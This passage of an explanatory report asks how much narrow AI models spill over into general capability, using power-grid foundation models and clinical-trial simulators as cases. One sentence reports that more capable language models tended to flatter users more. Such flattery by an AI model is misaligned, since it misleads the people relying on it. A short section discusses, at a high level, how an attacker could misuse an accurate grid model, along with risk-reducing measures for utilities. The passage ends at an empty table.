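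As an invented example, suppose two different sequences of switching leave a power grid in the same condition, and researchers fine-tune 100 copies of a grid model, each on a different yes-or-no task. If 95 copies give the same answer for both sequences, the pair scores 0.95. If only 55 do, the model is evidently responding to something other than the condition of the grid. A model that always answered "yes" would score 1, so the probe also measures how often the copies give different answers for different conditions.

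In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded 1,000 observations of each, for a total of 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues therefore created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and fine-tuned the transformer on them. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

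The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces, it did badly on our solar system. They then used a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that would reproduce the transformer's answers. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they repeated this with a model that received the true state, they found the correct law every time.

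High accuracy within a domain is weak evidence of spillover, because a network can predict orbits accurately using shortcuts instead of Newton's laws. A network that had learned those laws might help with many problems in mechanics, but one that relied on shortcuts probably wouldn't.

However, the probe can miss other reusable structure because it tests only for the state that researchers have in mind. The orbit model might still have learned a general way to track several interleaved sequences. In tests on the board game Othello, architectures with better probe scores also transferred better to new tasks, such as working out which colour had more tiles. But all of those tasks concerned the Othello board, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to other domains.

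Making a narrow model more trustworthy could also make it more reusable. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture, from which researchers recovered the law of gravity. The auditable models that Dalrymple wanted should contain the real laws more often than an opaque predictor would, although scientists have already published most of those laws.

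### Training a general agent in the simulator

Measuring the second route out of a domain requires a different experiment. Testers make three copies of a general agent. One gets no further training, another trains in the narrow simulator, and the third gets an equal amount of training in some other environment. All three then attempt tasks from domains that the testers chose in advance and kept out of the training.

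Suppose the untrained copy solves 40% of the held-out tasks, the copy trained in a warehouse simulator solves 45%, and the copy trained in the grid simulator solves 46%. Training in the grid simulator adds six percentage points, but only one of them depends on using that simulator rather than the warehouse one. If AI companies already have plenty of other training environments, releasing the grid simulator would add about one point to what they could achieve. If they are short of environments, it could add closer to six.

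The held-out tasks also have to be different enough from the training tasks. Schwoebel and colleagues trained models on 60 simulated medical specialties and tested them on 20 others. Accuracy rose from 37% to 66% in a model with 500 million parameters. This large gain is still a within-domain result, because every specialty used the same kind of problem, in which the model matches symptoms to diseases using the disease profiles provided. When they trained on unrelated worlds that shared no skill, they found no transfer, and a model that had mastered one world did no better than chance on another.

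### Methods that other developers copy

No comparable metric exists for reuse of methods. Researchers working with weights or a simulator can compare models with and without the narrow training, but to measure the effect of a published idea they would have to compare the actual history of AI with one in which nobody published it. The spread of Dreamer, for example, doesn't show how long other developers would have taken to find something equivalent.

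Researchers can measure part of the spillover by adding a method developed for a narrow model to a broad one and comparing the result with an unmodified copy. The comparison gives the size of the improvement, but not whether it would have happened without the narrow work. It also requires testing the method on a broad model, which a cautious team may want to avoid.

Before publishing a method, a team could ask people who build broad models whether it solves a problem they have and how soon they would expect to solve it themselves. If most say three months, publication probably brings the improvement forward by about that much. Their estimates will be rough, and the best-informed reviewers may work for companies that would benefit from the method.

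Adoption data, such as citations, copied code and technical reports, becomes available later and can show who used a method and in what kinds of model. It misses secret use within companies, and researchers may cite a method out of courtesy without having used it. Even a clear record of adoption doesn't show whether the developers had a good alternative. Expert review and adoption data can identify methods that are obviously worth protecting, but they can't support a precise comparison between narrow and broad research.

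### Predicting transfer in advance

Testing every possible target would take a lot of work, so a simpler way to predict transfer would be useful. One candidate is epiplexity, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* as the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

The definition is based on compression. Imagine storing a dataset as a program that predicts it, plus the extra information needed to recover the exact data from the predictions. Among all programs that run within a given time, choose the one that minimises this total:

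length of the program + expected length of the extra information

Epiplexity is the length, in bits, of the chosen program. The remaining information in the data looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens. The area is then a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or 1 million bits. Random data would give roughly zero, because the loss never falls. A simple repeating pattern would also give very little, because the network learns it almost at once. A more rigorous estimate typically takes two to ten times as long to compute, but it often ranks datasets in a similar order.

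With the same number of tokens and compute, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess game records and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. Chess is a much narrower subject than the contents of photographs, so data about a narrow subject doesn't necessarily have little structure for a model to learn.

Finzi and colleagues also used the chess records to test transfer. They trained some models to read the moves and then the final position, and others to read the final position first and then work out the moves. The second task was harder and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder task were much better at judging which side was ahead.

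Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, but Finzi and colleagues emphasise that it doesn't measure whether any of that learning is useful for a particular task. It also tends to grow with data and compute, so comparisons between a grid model and a broad simulator should hold both constant. It is therefore better suited to deciding which narrow models need testing than to declaring any of them safe.

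A second candidate is correlation with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests of AI safety mostly measure how capable a model is. They collected results from dozens of language models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. For chat models, this single capability score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

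Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on general capability and 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 on a test of grid control. The rank correlation is 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A test of graduate-level science that researchers use to study the supervision of AI had a 77.7% correlation with general capability. A test of flattery had a correlation of −66.8%, which means more capable models tended to flatter users more.

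A high correlation between grid-control performance and general capability would suggest that general models will become good at grid control without special effort. Dalrymple made a similar judgement when he cancelled ARIA's specialised machine-learning work. But the correlation would not show that training on grids makes a model generally more capable. A better test of spillover would compare the same model's capability score before and after it trains on grids. Testers would also need harder benchmarks than those of 2024, because models that already score close to the maximum have little room to improve.

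### What a finding of no transfer is worth

Many tests of a narrow model will probably find no clear transfer. That result is more reassuring if the test could have detected even a small gain.

If two agents each attempt 200 held-out tasks and succeed at about half, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their success rates is roughly ±10 percentage points. Testers would usually miss a true gain of three points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 4,400 tasks per agent, or somewhat fewer if both attempted the same tasks. Testers would also have to repeat the training several times, because identical training runs can produce agents of different ability.

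A test can also be too easy. Schwoebel and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 78% to 81% on new medical specialties, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Their reference solver, which knew the rules, scored only 86%, so the model had little room to improve. The result could mean that there was no benefit, or that there was one a harder test would have revealed.

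Before they begin, testers should therefore choose the smallest gain that would matter. Even a small gain may matter if funders plan many narrow models. Afterwards, testers should report the largest gain consistent with the results. An estimate of one point with an interval from −2 to 4 makes a ten-point gain very unlikely but doesn't rule out a three-point one. It also helps to run the same test on an environment already known to improve general agents. If the test misses that improvement, it would probably miss spillover from a grid simulator too.

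The choice of target tasks can hide spillover even in a very large test. In Lee, Du and colleagues' study, training on 1,000 abdominal CT samples helped as much with abdominal MRI as training on 560 MRI samples, but only as much with head and neck PET as training on 40 PET samples. Researchers who tested only on the PET scans would have concluded that CT training hardly transfers. Similarly, testing only on puzzles in the chess experiment would have hidden the advantage of the harder training task.

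The scoring rule can change the conclusion. Schwoebel and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 164 small programming problems and tested it on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Its success rate with a single attempt fell from 78% to 70%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts would work rose from 87% to 91%. A developer who can run tests on every attempt might therefore prefer the fine-tuned model, but one who needs the first answer to be right would do better with the original.

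A fair test of a grid model would therefore cover targets at several distances from its training domain, such as other grids, water networks, general planning and programming. It should include the abilities that AI companies most want to improve, even if they seem unrelated to electricity. The testers should publish the full list of targets in advance, because a team hoping to show its model is harmless could otherwise report only the ones that didn't improve.

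## Power-grid models: transfer from one grid to another

Researchers have already run the nearest of these tests, applying a model trained on some power grids to another. Power grids were among ARIA's candidate domains. Transfer between them should be relatively easy because they all obey the same physical laws and differ only in layout and equipment. A model that struggles to move between grids is less likely to be much use in a domain with different laws.

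### What grid engineers calculate

A power-flow calculation predicts how electricity will move through a grid. Given the grid's layout, the demand and the output of the generators, a solver finds the voltage at every bus (a connection point) and the power on every line. Grids run on alternating current (AC), so the exact equations are nonlinear, and the solver has to correct its answer repeatedly until the power balances at every bus. The so-called DC approximation replaces the exact equations with linear ones, like those behind the line-outage formula. It is very fast but doesn't predict voltage levels or the flow of reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltages without delivering energy.

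Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. The time this takes can vary a lot. According to *GridSFM*, a standard solver needed 24 seconds for a 2,000-bus model of Texas at normal demand, but 83 seconds when demand was less than 10% higher.

Power flow and optimal power flow both describe a grid in a steady state. A dynamic simulation follows the seconds after a disturbance, such as a short circuit, when the generators' heavy rotors speed up and slow down relative to one another and may settle or fall out of step. Power flow and dynamic simulation are world models, whereas optimal power flow is closer to a policy.

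### How a grid foundation model works

A grid foundation model is a neural network that learns from many grids to do the work of these solvers. The term "foundation model" implies less here than it does for language models. *LUMINA* (2026), which introduces one such network for optimal power flow, uses the term for a model that has trained on varied operating conditions and several grid layouts, and that can handle new conditions and layouts without further training or after brief adaptation.

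The training examples come from conventional solvers. *GENCO* starts with a grid layout and scales demand up and down, following real hourly totals and adding random variation at each bus. It removes some lines, changes the electrical properties of others and solves each case. With 20 processor cores, this method can produce about 200,000 power-flow examples for a 118-bus grid in under 20 minutes. The demand at each bus is synthetic because utilities rarely publish these figures, which are sensitive.

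*Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DynGridFM, a model with only 1.08 million parameters that predicts how a grid behaves in the ten seconds after a disturbance. The main difficulty is that different grids contain different equipment. A simple description of a generator has two state variables, the rotor's angle and speed, while a detailed one has several more.

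DynGridFM first turns every bus, generator and controller into a component token, a list of 128 numbers. To make each token, it pads the component's state with zeros to a standard length and marks which entries are padding. It then adds the component's properties and any disturbance affecting it, and passes everything through a small encoder. All components on all grids share this encoder, so a larger grid simply produces more tokens.

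Next, graph attention lets each token collect information from the others. Ordinary attention calculates how much weight each token should give to every other token. DynGridFM adjusts these weights according to how many steps apart two components are, what kind of connection joins them and, if it is a power line, its electrical properties. The network can therefore learn that two generators on the same strong line affect each other more than two at opposite ends of the grid.

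The last part is a latent operator, a matrix that controls how a hidden version of the grid's state changes over time. Each component has eight hidden numbers, so a grid with 23 components has a 184 × 184 matrix. If Z(0) is the hidden state at the start and K is the matrix, the hidden state at time t is:

Z(t) = e^(Kt) × Z(0)

The network can calculate this for any time without working through the moments in between. It then converts the result back into voltages, rotor angles and other physical quantities.

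For example, suppose two hidden numbers describe the swing of one generator. K could make the pair circle once per second while shrinking by 39% per second, much as a rotor swings and gradually settles. Zhao and colleagues build K so that connections between components can only pass this motion around, while every component loses some of it. The hidden state therefore always shrinks, which keeps forecasts from growing without limit. This constraint may also make the worst accidents harder to predict, because when generators fall out of step, their angles keep moving apart.

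### How much data pretraining saves

Zhao and colleagues trained DynGridFM on nine grids, all variants of four systems with 4 to 26 generators. They simulated 2,000 disturbances on each grid. The held-out grid has 48 generators and 140 buses, and represents a region of north-eastern North America that some training grids partly cover.

After fine-tuning on 64 simulated disturbances from the new grid, the pretrained network was as accurate as an identical network trained from scratch on 128. The effective data transferred was therefore 128 − 64 = 64 simulations, and pretraining halved the amount of new data needed to reach that accuracy. With 256 simulations, the pretrained network did better than the network trained from scratch on 400, so the effective data transferred was more than 144 simulations.

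This is clear evidence of transfer, but the saving is small in practice. A conventional simulator takes about five seconds per disturbance on this grid, so running the 64 extra simulations would take just over five minutes on one processor core. Pretraining used 18,000 simulations. A team that had to run all of those itself would need to use the model on about 280 new grids, saving 64 simulations on each, to make up for them. Downloading the finished weights would let a team benefit immediately.

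Even after fine-tuning on 400 simulations, the median error on the new grid was more than six times as high as on the worst of the nine training grids. Zhao and colleagues think the error was higher because the new grid has nearly twice as many generators as any of the others and some equipment settings outside the range seen in training. They used the same learning rates for the networks with and without pretraining, so different rates might have narrowed the gap between the two.

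*GENCO* includes a similar test for power flow, with far more data. Its developers cut 100 smaller grids out of ten larger ones and pretrained on 900,000 cases. They then fine-tuned on a 118-bus grid and measured the power mismatch, the difference between the predicted power entering a bus and the power leaving it, which should be zero.

| Examples from the new grid | Mismatch with pretraining | Mismatch from scratch |
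|---|---|---|
| None | 11.07 MW | not applicable |
| 1,000 | 1.93 MW | 3.81 MW |
| 10,000 | 0.27 MW | 0.92 MW |

The DC approximation had a mismatch of 2.30 MW, so the pretrained model was useless on the new grid until it was trained on some data from that grid. With 250,000 examples, the network trained from scratch did better than the pretrained one, which resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues described.

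Real grid measurements are scarcer than simulated data, which are easy to generate for a small test grid. *GENCO* fine-tuned a pretrained network on 15,000 snapshots from about a year of half-hourly data from Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility. The network's mismatch was 3.36 MW, compared with 21.1 MW for a network trained from scratch and 2.90 MW for the DC approximation. Pretraining helped a lot, but it used synthetic data for the same Hydro-Québec grid, so the result shows transfer from simulation to reality, not from one grid to another.

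The benefit can also vary between new grids. *GridSFM* used a network's predictions as starting points for a conventional solver of optimal power flow. On a 10,000-bus grid outside the pretraining data, the solver succeeded in all 100 test cases when the pretrained network had been fine-tuned on 100 solved examples. When the network had no pretraining and learned from 1,000 examples, the solver succeeded in only 19. On an unfamiliar 6,470-bus grid, however, the fine-tuned network's starting points made the solver only about 2% faster than a standard starting point did.

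### Altered lines, heavier loads and unfamiliar grids

In November 2026, Jolotia and Pareek published independent tests of GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*. They changed the lines of familiar grids, increased demand beyond the training range and tried grids that the models had never seen. They used the DC approximation as their baseline, reasoning that a useful model should at least beat it.

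The table shows the models' errors relative to the DC approximation, except where noted. The measured quantity differs between models, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Condition | GENCO | LUMINA | GridSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar grid, normal conditions | 7.6 times better after fine-tuning | 5 times better | 7 times better at respecting reactive-power limits |
| Selected lines made much longer | Over 2 times worse at 10 times the length | 1.8 times worse at 6 times the length | No worse at any length tested |
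| Demand at the grid's limit | Own error grows 100- to 1,000-fold | 16 times worse | Still better |
| Unfamiliar grid, zero-shot | Worse on every grid | 17 times worse on a grid similar to its training grids | Up to 10 times worse, on the least similar grid |

LUMINA handles longer lines poorly because its inputs don't include a line's resistance, reactance or capacity. Its answer therefore stays the same however long the line becomes. Users can check the power mismatch without knowing the right answer, but it also stayed the same as the true error grew, so they would get no warning.

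GridSFM performed best under heavy demand, probably because its training data included more of it. That data covered demand up to 1.20 times normal, while LUMINA's reached only 1.01 times. The grid's limit was 1.31 times. But GridSFM still returned answers when demand was so high that no solution existed.

Similarity to the training grids didn't reliably predict how well a model would transfer. Jolotia and Pareek compared grids on five properties, including the number of buses and the number of loops. LUMINA failed badly on a grid that was within its training range on all five. These properties don't fully determine how a change at one bus affects the others, so a grid can resemble the training grids on all five and still behave differently.

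### Why an extra line is harder than a missing one

All three models performed worse with an added line than with a missing one. The fine-tuned GENCO's error rose by a factor of up to 5.5 when lines were missing and up to 20 when one was added, but stayed below the DC approximation's error. GridSFM's answers could be unusable even when their error in total generation cost was small. With one type of added line, that error stayed at 1.1%, but generators near the change exceeded their reactive-power limits by 482% of their operating range, up from 23%.

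GENCO had trained on grids with a line missing but never on one with an extra line. Suppose two towns are joined by three identical lines, each with a strength of 1. The lines have a combined strength of 3, and losing one or two reduces it to 2 or 1. A network trained on these cases can interpolate to estimate the answer for any strength between 1 and 3. A fourth line raises the strength to 4, which is outside that range, so the network has to extrapolate.

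For a whole grid, a matrix replaces the single number. Jolotia and Pareek show that, if everything else stays the same, removing lines can only lower this matrix, in a precise mathematical sense, and adding a line raises it. The new grid therefore lies outside every possible mixture of the outage cases. Their proof uses the DC equations, so it is only a guide to how networks behave on the AC problem. It also can't fully explain the results for LUMINA and GridSFM, because those models had trained only on intact grids, with no lines missing.

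A conventional solver doesn't have this difficulty, because it applies the same equations to any layout. As the number of fine-tuning examples from the original grid rose from 10,000 to 250,000, GENCO's error on that grid kept falling, but its error on altered grids stopped falling. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues studied had a similar weakness.

*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) also tested GridSFM, on synthetic grids of Texas and South Carolina, and reported similar results. The costs of the model's zero-shot solutions were close to the optimum, but in a typical Texas case the largest mismatch was 648 MW, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Every prediction still needed a conventional solver to make it usable.

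*A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for transfer. They trained an encoder on grids with at most 270 buses, froze it and applied it to a grid with 70,000. Separate networks used its output for four tasks, including calculating power flow and predicting whether a grid would stay stable after a fault. The average error in voltage angle on the 70,000-bus grid was only 0.108 degrees.

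Most of that accuracy came from equations that Huang and colleagues built into the system. The power-flow network's input included a version of the DC approximation, which by itself had an average error of 17.1 degrees. The network reduced this to 13.8 degrees, and four rounds of physics-based correction produced the remaining improvement. On a 25,000-bus grid, the network contributed more, reducing the error from 1.46 to 0.585 degrees before correction. Engineers have known the correction equations for decades, so anyone who used them elsewhere would gain nothing from the trained model.

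### Beyond power systems

Huang and colleagues' four tasks all concern power grids, as do all the other tests described so far. No one appears to have published a test of a grid foundation model on a task outside power systems. Any estimate of general spillover must therefore rely on the transfer between grids and on how the models are built.

The transfer between grids suggests that the weights of power-grid models would add little to general AI. These models often fail on a new grid without further training, even though the physical laws are the same, and a language model learning to program would have much less in common with them than another grid does. Fine-tuning can still make the transfer useful. GENCO was far worse than the DC approximation on the 118-bus grid at first, but its pretraining halved the error once it was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Water and gas networks also have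 flows that must balance at every junction, so they may benefit in the same way, and testing this would be inexpensive.

Input formats are another obstacle. DynGridFM takes quantities such as rotor angles, while GridSFM represents a grid as seven kinds of object, including generators and transformers, and returns generator settings. Neither accepts text or images. A developer could replace the outer layers, but the remaining layers offer little to reuse. DynGridFM, GridSFM and the largest version of GENCO have between 1 million and 20 million parameters, all trained on grid data, and none is built on a general base model.

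A text format would make reuse easier. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) describes a system that combines a graph network with a language model to predict the severity of cascading failures. When moved from a 118-bus grid to a 300-bus grid, the system was 72% accurate without any labelled examples from the new grid, the best overall result among the models compared. With 1,000 labelled examples, its accuracy rose to 83%. However, most of such a system's general abilities would come from the language model's original training, not from the grid data.

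Methods may spread more easily than weights, and they already spread within power systems. GENCO's shared architecture is one example, although *Mycelium* (2026) points out that it needs separately trained weights for each task and grid. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) calls power systems a "high-impact testing ground" for methods that learn from networks of connected objects. So far, the grid models have borrowed heavily from general machine learning. DynGridFM adjusts attention with a method from a 2021 paper on general graphs, and GridSFM uses a faster form of attention published in 2020. Grid researchers may well develop better ways to make neural networks obey physical constraints. These would be valuable in engineering but probably less so for general agents.

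### Training agents in a grid simulator

A grid simulator can help an agent even if the agent cannot use a grid model's weights. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents 39 tasks in which an agent tries to keep a simulated grid running for a month, making a decision every five minutes. In 32 tasks, the agent can switch lines or rearrange connections at substations. In the other seven, it adjusts generators and, on some grids, batteries. The reward depends on how long the grid keeps running, how heavily loaded its lines are and how much the agent's actions cost.

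This was difficult for standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO, one of the most widely used, kept a 14-bus grid running for an average of 74% of the month. Adding a rule to do nothing while all lines were below 95% of capacity raised this to 99%. On a 36-bus grid with random line failures, the figure was 6%, or 29% with a rule that restored the original layout whenever it was safe. These results come from training limited to 48 hours, and Dogoulis and Cordy's 2026 controller shows that better methods exist. But much of the improvement in RL2Grid came from rules based on human operators' practice, and an agent couldn't use those rules in another domain.

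Marchesini and colleagues hope their benchmark, RL2Grid, will lead to general advances in reinforcement learning, but they tested their small, specialised agents only on grids. No published experiment seems to have trained a general agent on a grid simulator and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Such an experiment would be easy to set up, because RL2Grid uses a standard interface and a developer could describe the state of the grid in words. A simulated month contains more than 8,000 decisions, which the computer scores automatically. AI companies look for training environments with many decisions and automatic scoring, but many other environments offer both.

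A learned model could make this practice much faster. DynGridFM is roughly 1,000 times faster on a graphics processor than a conventional simulator on one processor core. But an agent looks for actions with a high predicted reward, so it may choose actions whose reward the model wrongly overestimates. Many of RL2Grid's actions change the layout of the grid, and layout changes caused large errors in all three models that Jolotia and Pareek tested. For now, a hand-written simulator is probably better for training agents.

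### How a grid model could help an attacker

Grid operators use accurate models to compare the effects of possible disruptions, and an attacker could do the same. Several of RL2Grid's environments include an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random to represent events such as bad weather. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could include adversarial agents designed to challenge a particular controller. Such an agent would help developers find and fix weaknesses, but it would be dangerous if an attacker had both the agent and an accurate model of a real grid.

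A learned model would probably add less to an attacker's abilities than its accuracy suggests, because conventional solvers are already available and usually more reliable. A neural network's main advantage is speed, which matters when there are too many combinations of failures to check one by one. *GENCO* proposes using its network to screen every case and a conventional solver to recheck the critical ones. An attacker could do the same, which would compensate for many of the network's mistakes. The attacker would still need a way to cause the disruption, since a model doesn't provide access to any equipment.

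An attacker would also need information about the real grid, which may be harder to get than a model. Weights trained on public test grids reveal little about a particular utility's network, but fine-tuning on the utility's confidential data could make them reveal more. This is especially true of a design like LUMINA's, whose inputs leave out the electrical properties of individual lines. The model can be accurate on a grid it was trained on only if its weights encode some of those properties' effects.

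Operators who rely on learned models also face the risk that someone could falsify the measurements or grid layout a model receives. The false inputs might fall outside the model's training range, where it may give a bad answer without warning. Checking important predictions with a conventional solver reduces this risk but takes more time.

A utility could therefore share its model's architecture and the weights trained on public grids, but keep its real layouts, measurements and fine-tuned weights private. Withholding them would make it harder to misuse the model against that utility's grid.

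## Patient and clinical-trial simulators

Clinical trials were also among ARIA's candidate domains. Engineers know the equations that govern a power grid, but nobody can write equations that predict how one person's cancer will progress, so developers have to build patient models mostly from medical records. Some start with an untrained network and others with a general language model, which makes medicine a good field for studying how much of a narrow model's ability comes from data in its domain.

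### From one patient to a whole trial

A clinical digital twin is a computer model of a patient that predicts the course of a disease under stated conditions. The simplest twins predict what would happen without the treatment a trial is testing. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) used twins that predict how someone with early Alzheimer's disease would do on a placebo. These twins don't take the drug as an input, so they can't compare treatments.

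A more ambitious model predicts how a patient would respond to a treatment. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts drugs, procedures and monitoring choices among the actions that can be inputs to such a model.

*Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) explains that to simulate a whole trial, the model has to generate the patients as well as their responses, while the trial team makes assumptions about visits and dropouts. The team then runs its planned analysis on many simulated trials to see how often it would detect a real effect. Errors in the simulated patients compound errors in their responses, so Yang considers such simulations most useful for exploring and designing trials.

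Much of this work is at an early stage. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a medical world model. The definition requires a learned model of how a patient or medical environment changes, and the model must have been tested.

### How a digital twin enters a trial analysis

The most established use of a digital twin is prognostic adjustment, which corrects for differences between patients that predate the trial. Suppose a trial measures how many points patients lose on a memory test over 18 months. Before anyone sees the results, a model predicts how many points each patient would lose on placebo. By chance, the patients in the drug group are slightly sicker, so their average predicted loss is 8 points, compared with 7 in the placebo group. Both groups then lose an average of 7 points.

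A simple comparison shows no effect. But if actual loss rises by one point for each extra point of predicted loss, the drug group would have lost 8 points without the drug, so the adjusted estimate is a benefit of 1 point. In a real trial, a regression estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and a useless predictor gets a weight close to zero.

Adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each group, Yang gives this approximation:

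variance after adjustment = (1 − ρ²) × variance before

With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls by 9%, so a trial could enrol about 91 patients instead of 100 without losing precision. Wang and colleagues tested the method on data from AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial with 453 patients. According to Yang, it reduced the unexplained variance by about 9–15% on selected cognitive outcomes. With the same reduction, a new trial of that size would need roughly 40 to 70 fewer patients.

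A poor prediction wastes effort here but doesn't bias the result, because researchers still assign patients at random and observe every outcome. The European Medicines Agency issued a favourable opinion on one version of the method in 2022. Replacing the placebo group with digital twins is much riskier. If ordinary care has improved since the model was trained, placebo patients might now lose only 6 points when the model predicts 7. A drug that does nothing would then appear to prevent the loss of one point, and without a placebo group, researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the trial's data.

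### Three ways to build a patient model

The Alzheimer's twins come from a line of small networks trained on trial records. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes the original model, a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine trained on data from 1,909 people in the placebo groups of 28 trials. It reproduced the correlations between measurements well but predicted individual patients with only modest accuracy. An independent method that looked up similar past patients reduced the number of participants a trial needed by about as much. The benefit therefore seems to come from ordinary prognostic statistics, and someone who copied the network's weights would gain little that a table of past patients couldn't provide.

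A much larger model can still be trained on medical records alone. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet uses the architecture of Qwen2, a general language model, but its training started from random weights. Its 7,105 tokens stand for things such as diagnoses, prescriptions, ranges of test results and intervals of time. The model reads a patient's history and generates the events that follow, one at a time. To estimate the risk of a condition, it generates many possible futures and calculates the share that include that condition. If 6 of 60 futures include heart failure, the estimated risk is 10%.

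The largest Comet model, with 1 billion parameters, matched or beat task-specific models on most of 78 prediction tasks. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Waxler and colleagues also worked out how the best model size and amount of data grow with computing power. The exponents were 0.520 and 0.512, close to the 0.49 and 0.51 that other researchers had found for language. In this case, methods moved from broad AI to a narrow domain, which is the opposite of spillover.

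*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trained on sequences of medical events but started with Qwen language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The data covered about 110,000 hospital stays. EHRWorld predicts the result when a doctor orders a blood test. If the doctor gives a drug, the model only adds it to the patient's history, where it can affect later predictions. The inputs also include diagnoses from the discharge summary, which a doctor wouldn't have on the first day.

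The third approach adapts a general language model with a small amount of trial data. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) built TWIN-GPT by fine-tuning ChatGPT on a breast cancer trial with 2,887 patients and on a separate dataset of trial outcomes. For each patient, the prompt included the five most similar records, and the model predicted side effects and medication at the next visit. The researchers chose ChatGPT because it already had broad medical knowledge, which they hoped would fill gaps in the trial data.

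All three approaches serve the same narrow purpose, but their weights differ greatly in how much general capability someone could get from them. Comet can only generate medical codes and can't process ordinary sentences, while EHRWorld, which is built on Qwen, contains most of a general language model. Since anyone can already download the Qwen models, publishing EHRWorld's weights would add only what its medical training contributed.

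### What the domain training added

Mu and colleagues measured that contribution directly by testing the original Qwen models alongside the fine-tuned ones. The models had to simulate entire hospital stays, and the overall score combined the accuracy of numerical results, classifications of results as normal or abnormal, and labels such as microbiology findings. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.456 before medical training and 0.765 afterwards. GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, scored 0.618.

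About two-thirds of that gain came from the labels, where the score rose from 0.285 to 0.913. The share of numerical predictions within 25% of the true value rose much less, from 66% to 72%. Some of the improvement in labels may come from learning how one hospital records its findings, which would help little elsewhere.

*Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. Its method, DT-GPT, fine-tunes BioMistral, a biomedical language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers applied it separately to three sets of patients. The table shows how much lower DT-GPT's forecasting error was than each alternative's.

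| Patients | BioMistral without fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning | Best model without a language base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 47.9% | 22.9% | 3.4% |
| Intensive care | 29.1% | 19.9% | 1.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 61.1% | 21.1% | 1.8% |

The best alternatives in the last column were LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and a specialised forecasting network. Neither was trained on language, yet both came within a few per cent of DT-GPT. Most of DT-GPT's forecasting accuracy therefore seems to come from patient data. Because it was built on a language model, DT-GPT could also still chat after fine-tuning, handle spelling mistakes in its input and forecast some measurements it hadn't trained on.

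These comparisons don't fully separate the two contributions because they lack the control that Hernandez and colleagues used, an identical network trained from random weights on the same records. TWIN-GPT's main comparisons separate them even less, because the models it is compared with differ from it in both base model and method.

### Do trial simulators respond to the drug?

A model can predict trial results well without knowing anything about the treatment, because in many trials the disease, the outcome measure and the type of patient already provide a lot of information about the likely result. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, November 2026) presents a test that isolates the drug's contribution.

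Koyun started with 30,119 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and extracted 9,996 usable comparisons between treatment groups from 7,207 of them. One of the models was a set of decision trees trained on registry results posted before 2023. Koyun trained one version with all the information and a second version with the drug's name and description removed. The three language models received no extra training and simply read each trial's protocol, with or without the drug. The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later, and the models had to predict the difference in outcome rates between two groups. Koyun then calculated:

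interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown ÷ squared error with the drug hidden)

If showing the model the drug reduces the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.04, the skill is 0.2, and if the error doesn't change, the skill is zero. The middle columns below show how much each model reduced the error compared with always predicting the average effect.

| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
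|---|---|---|---|
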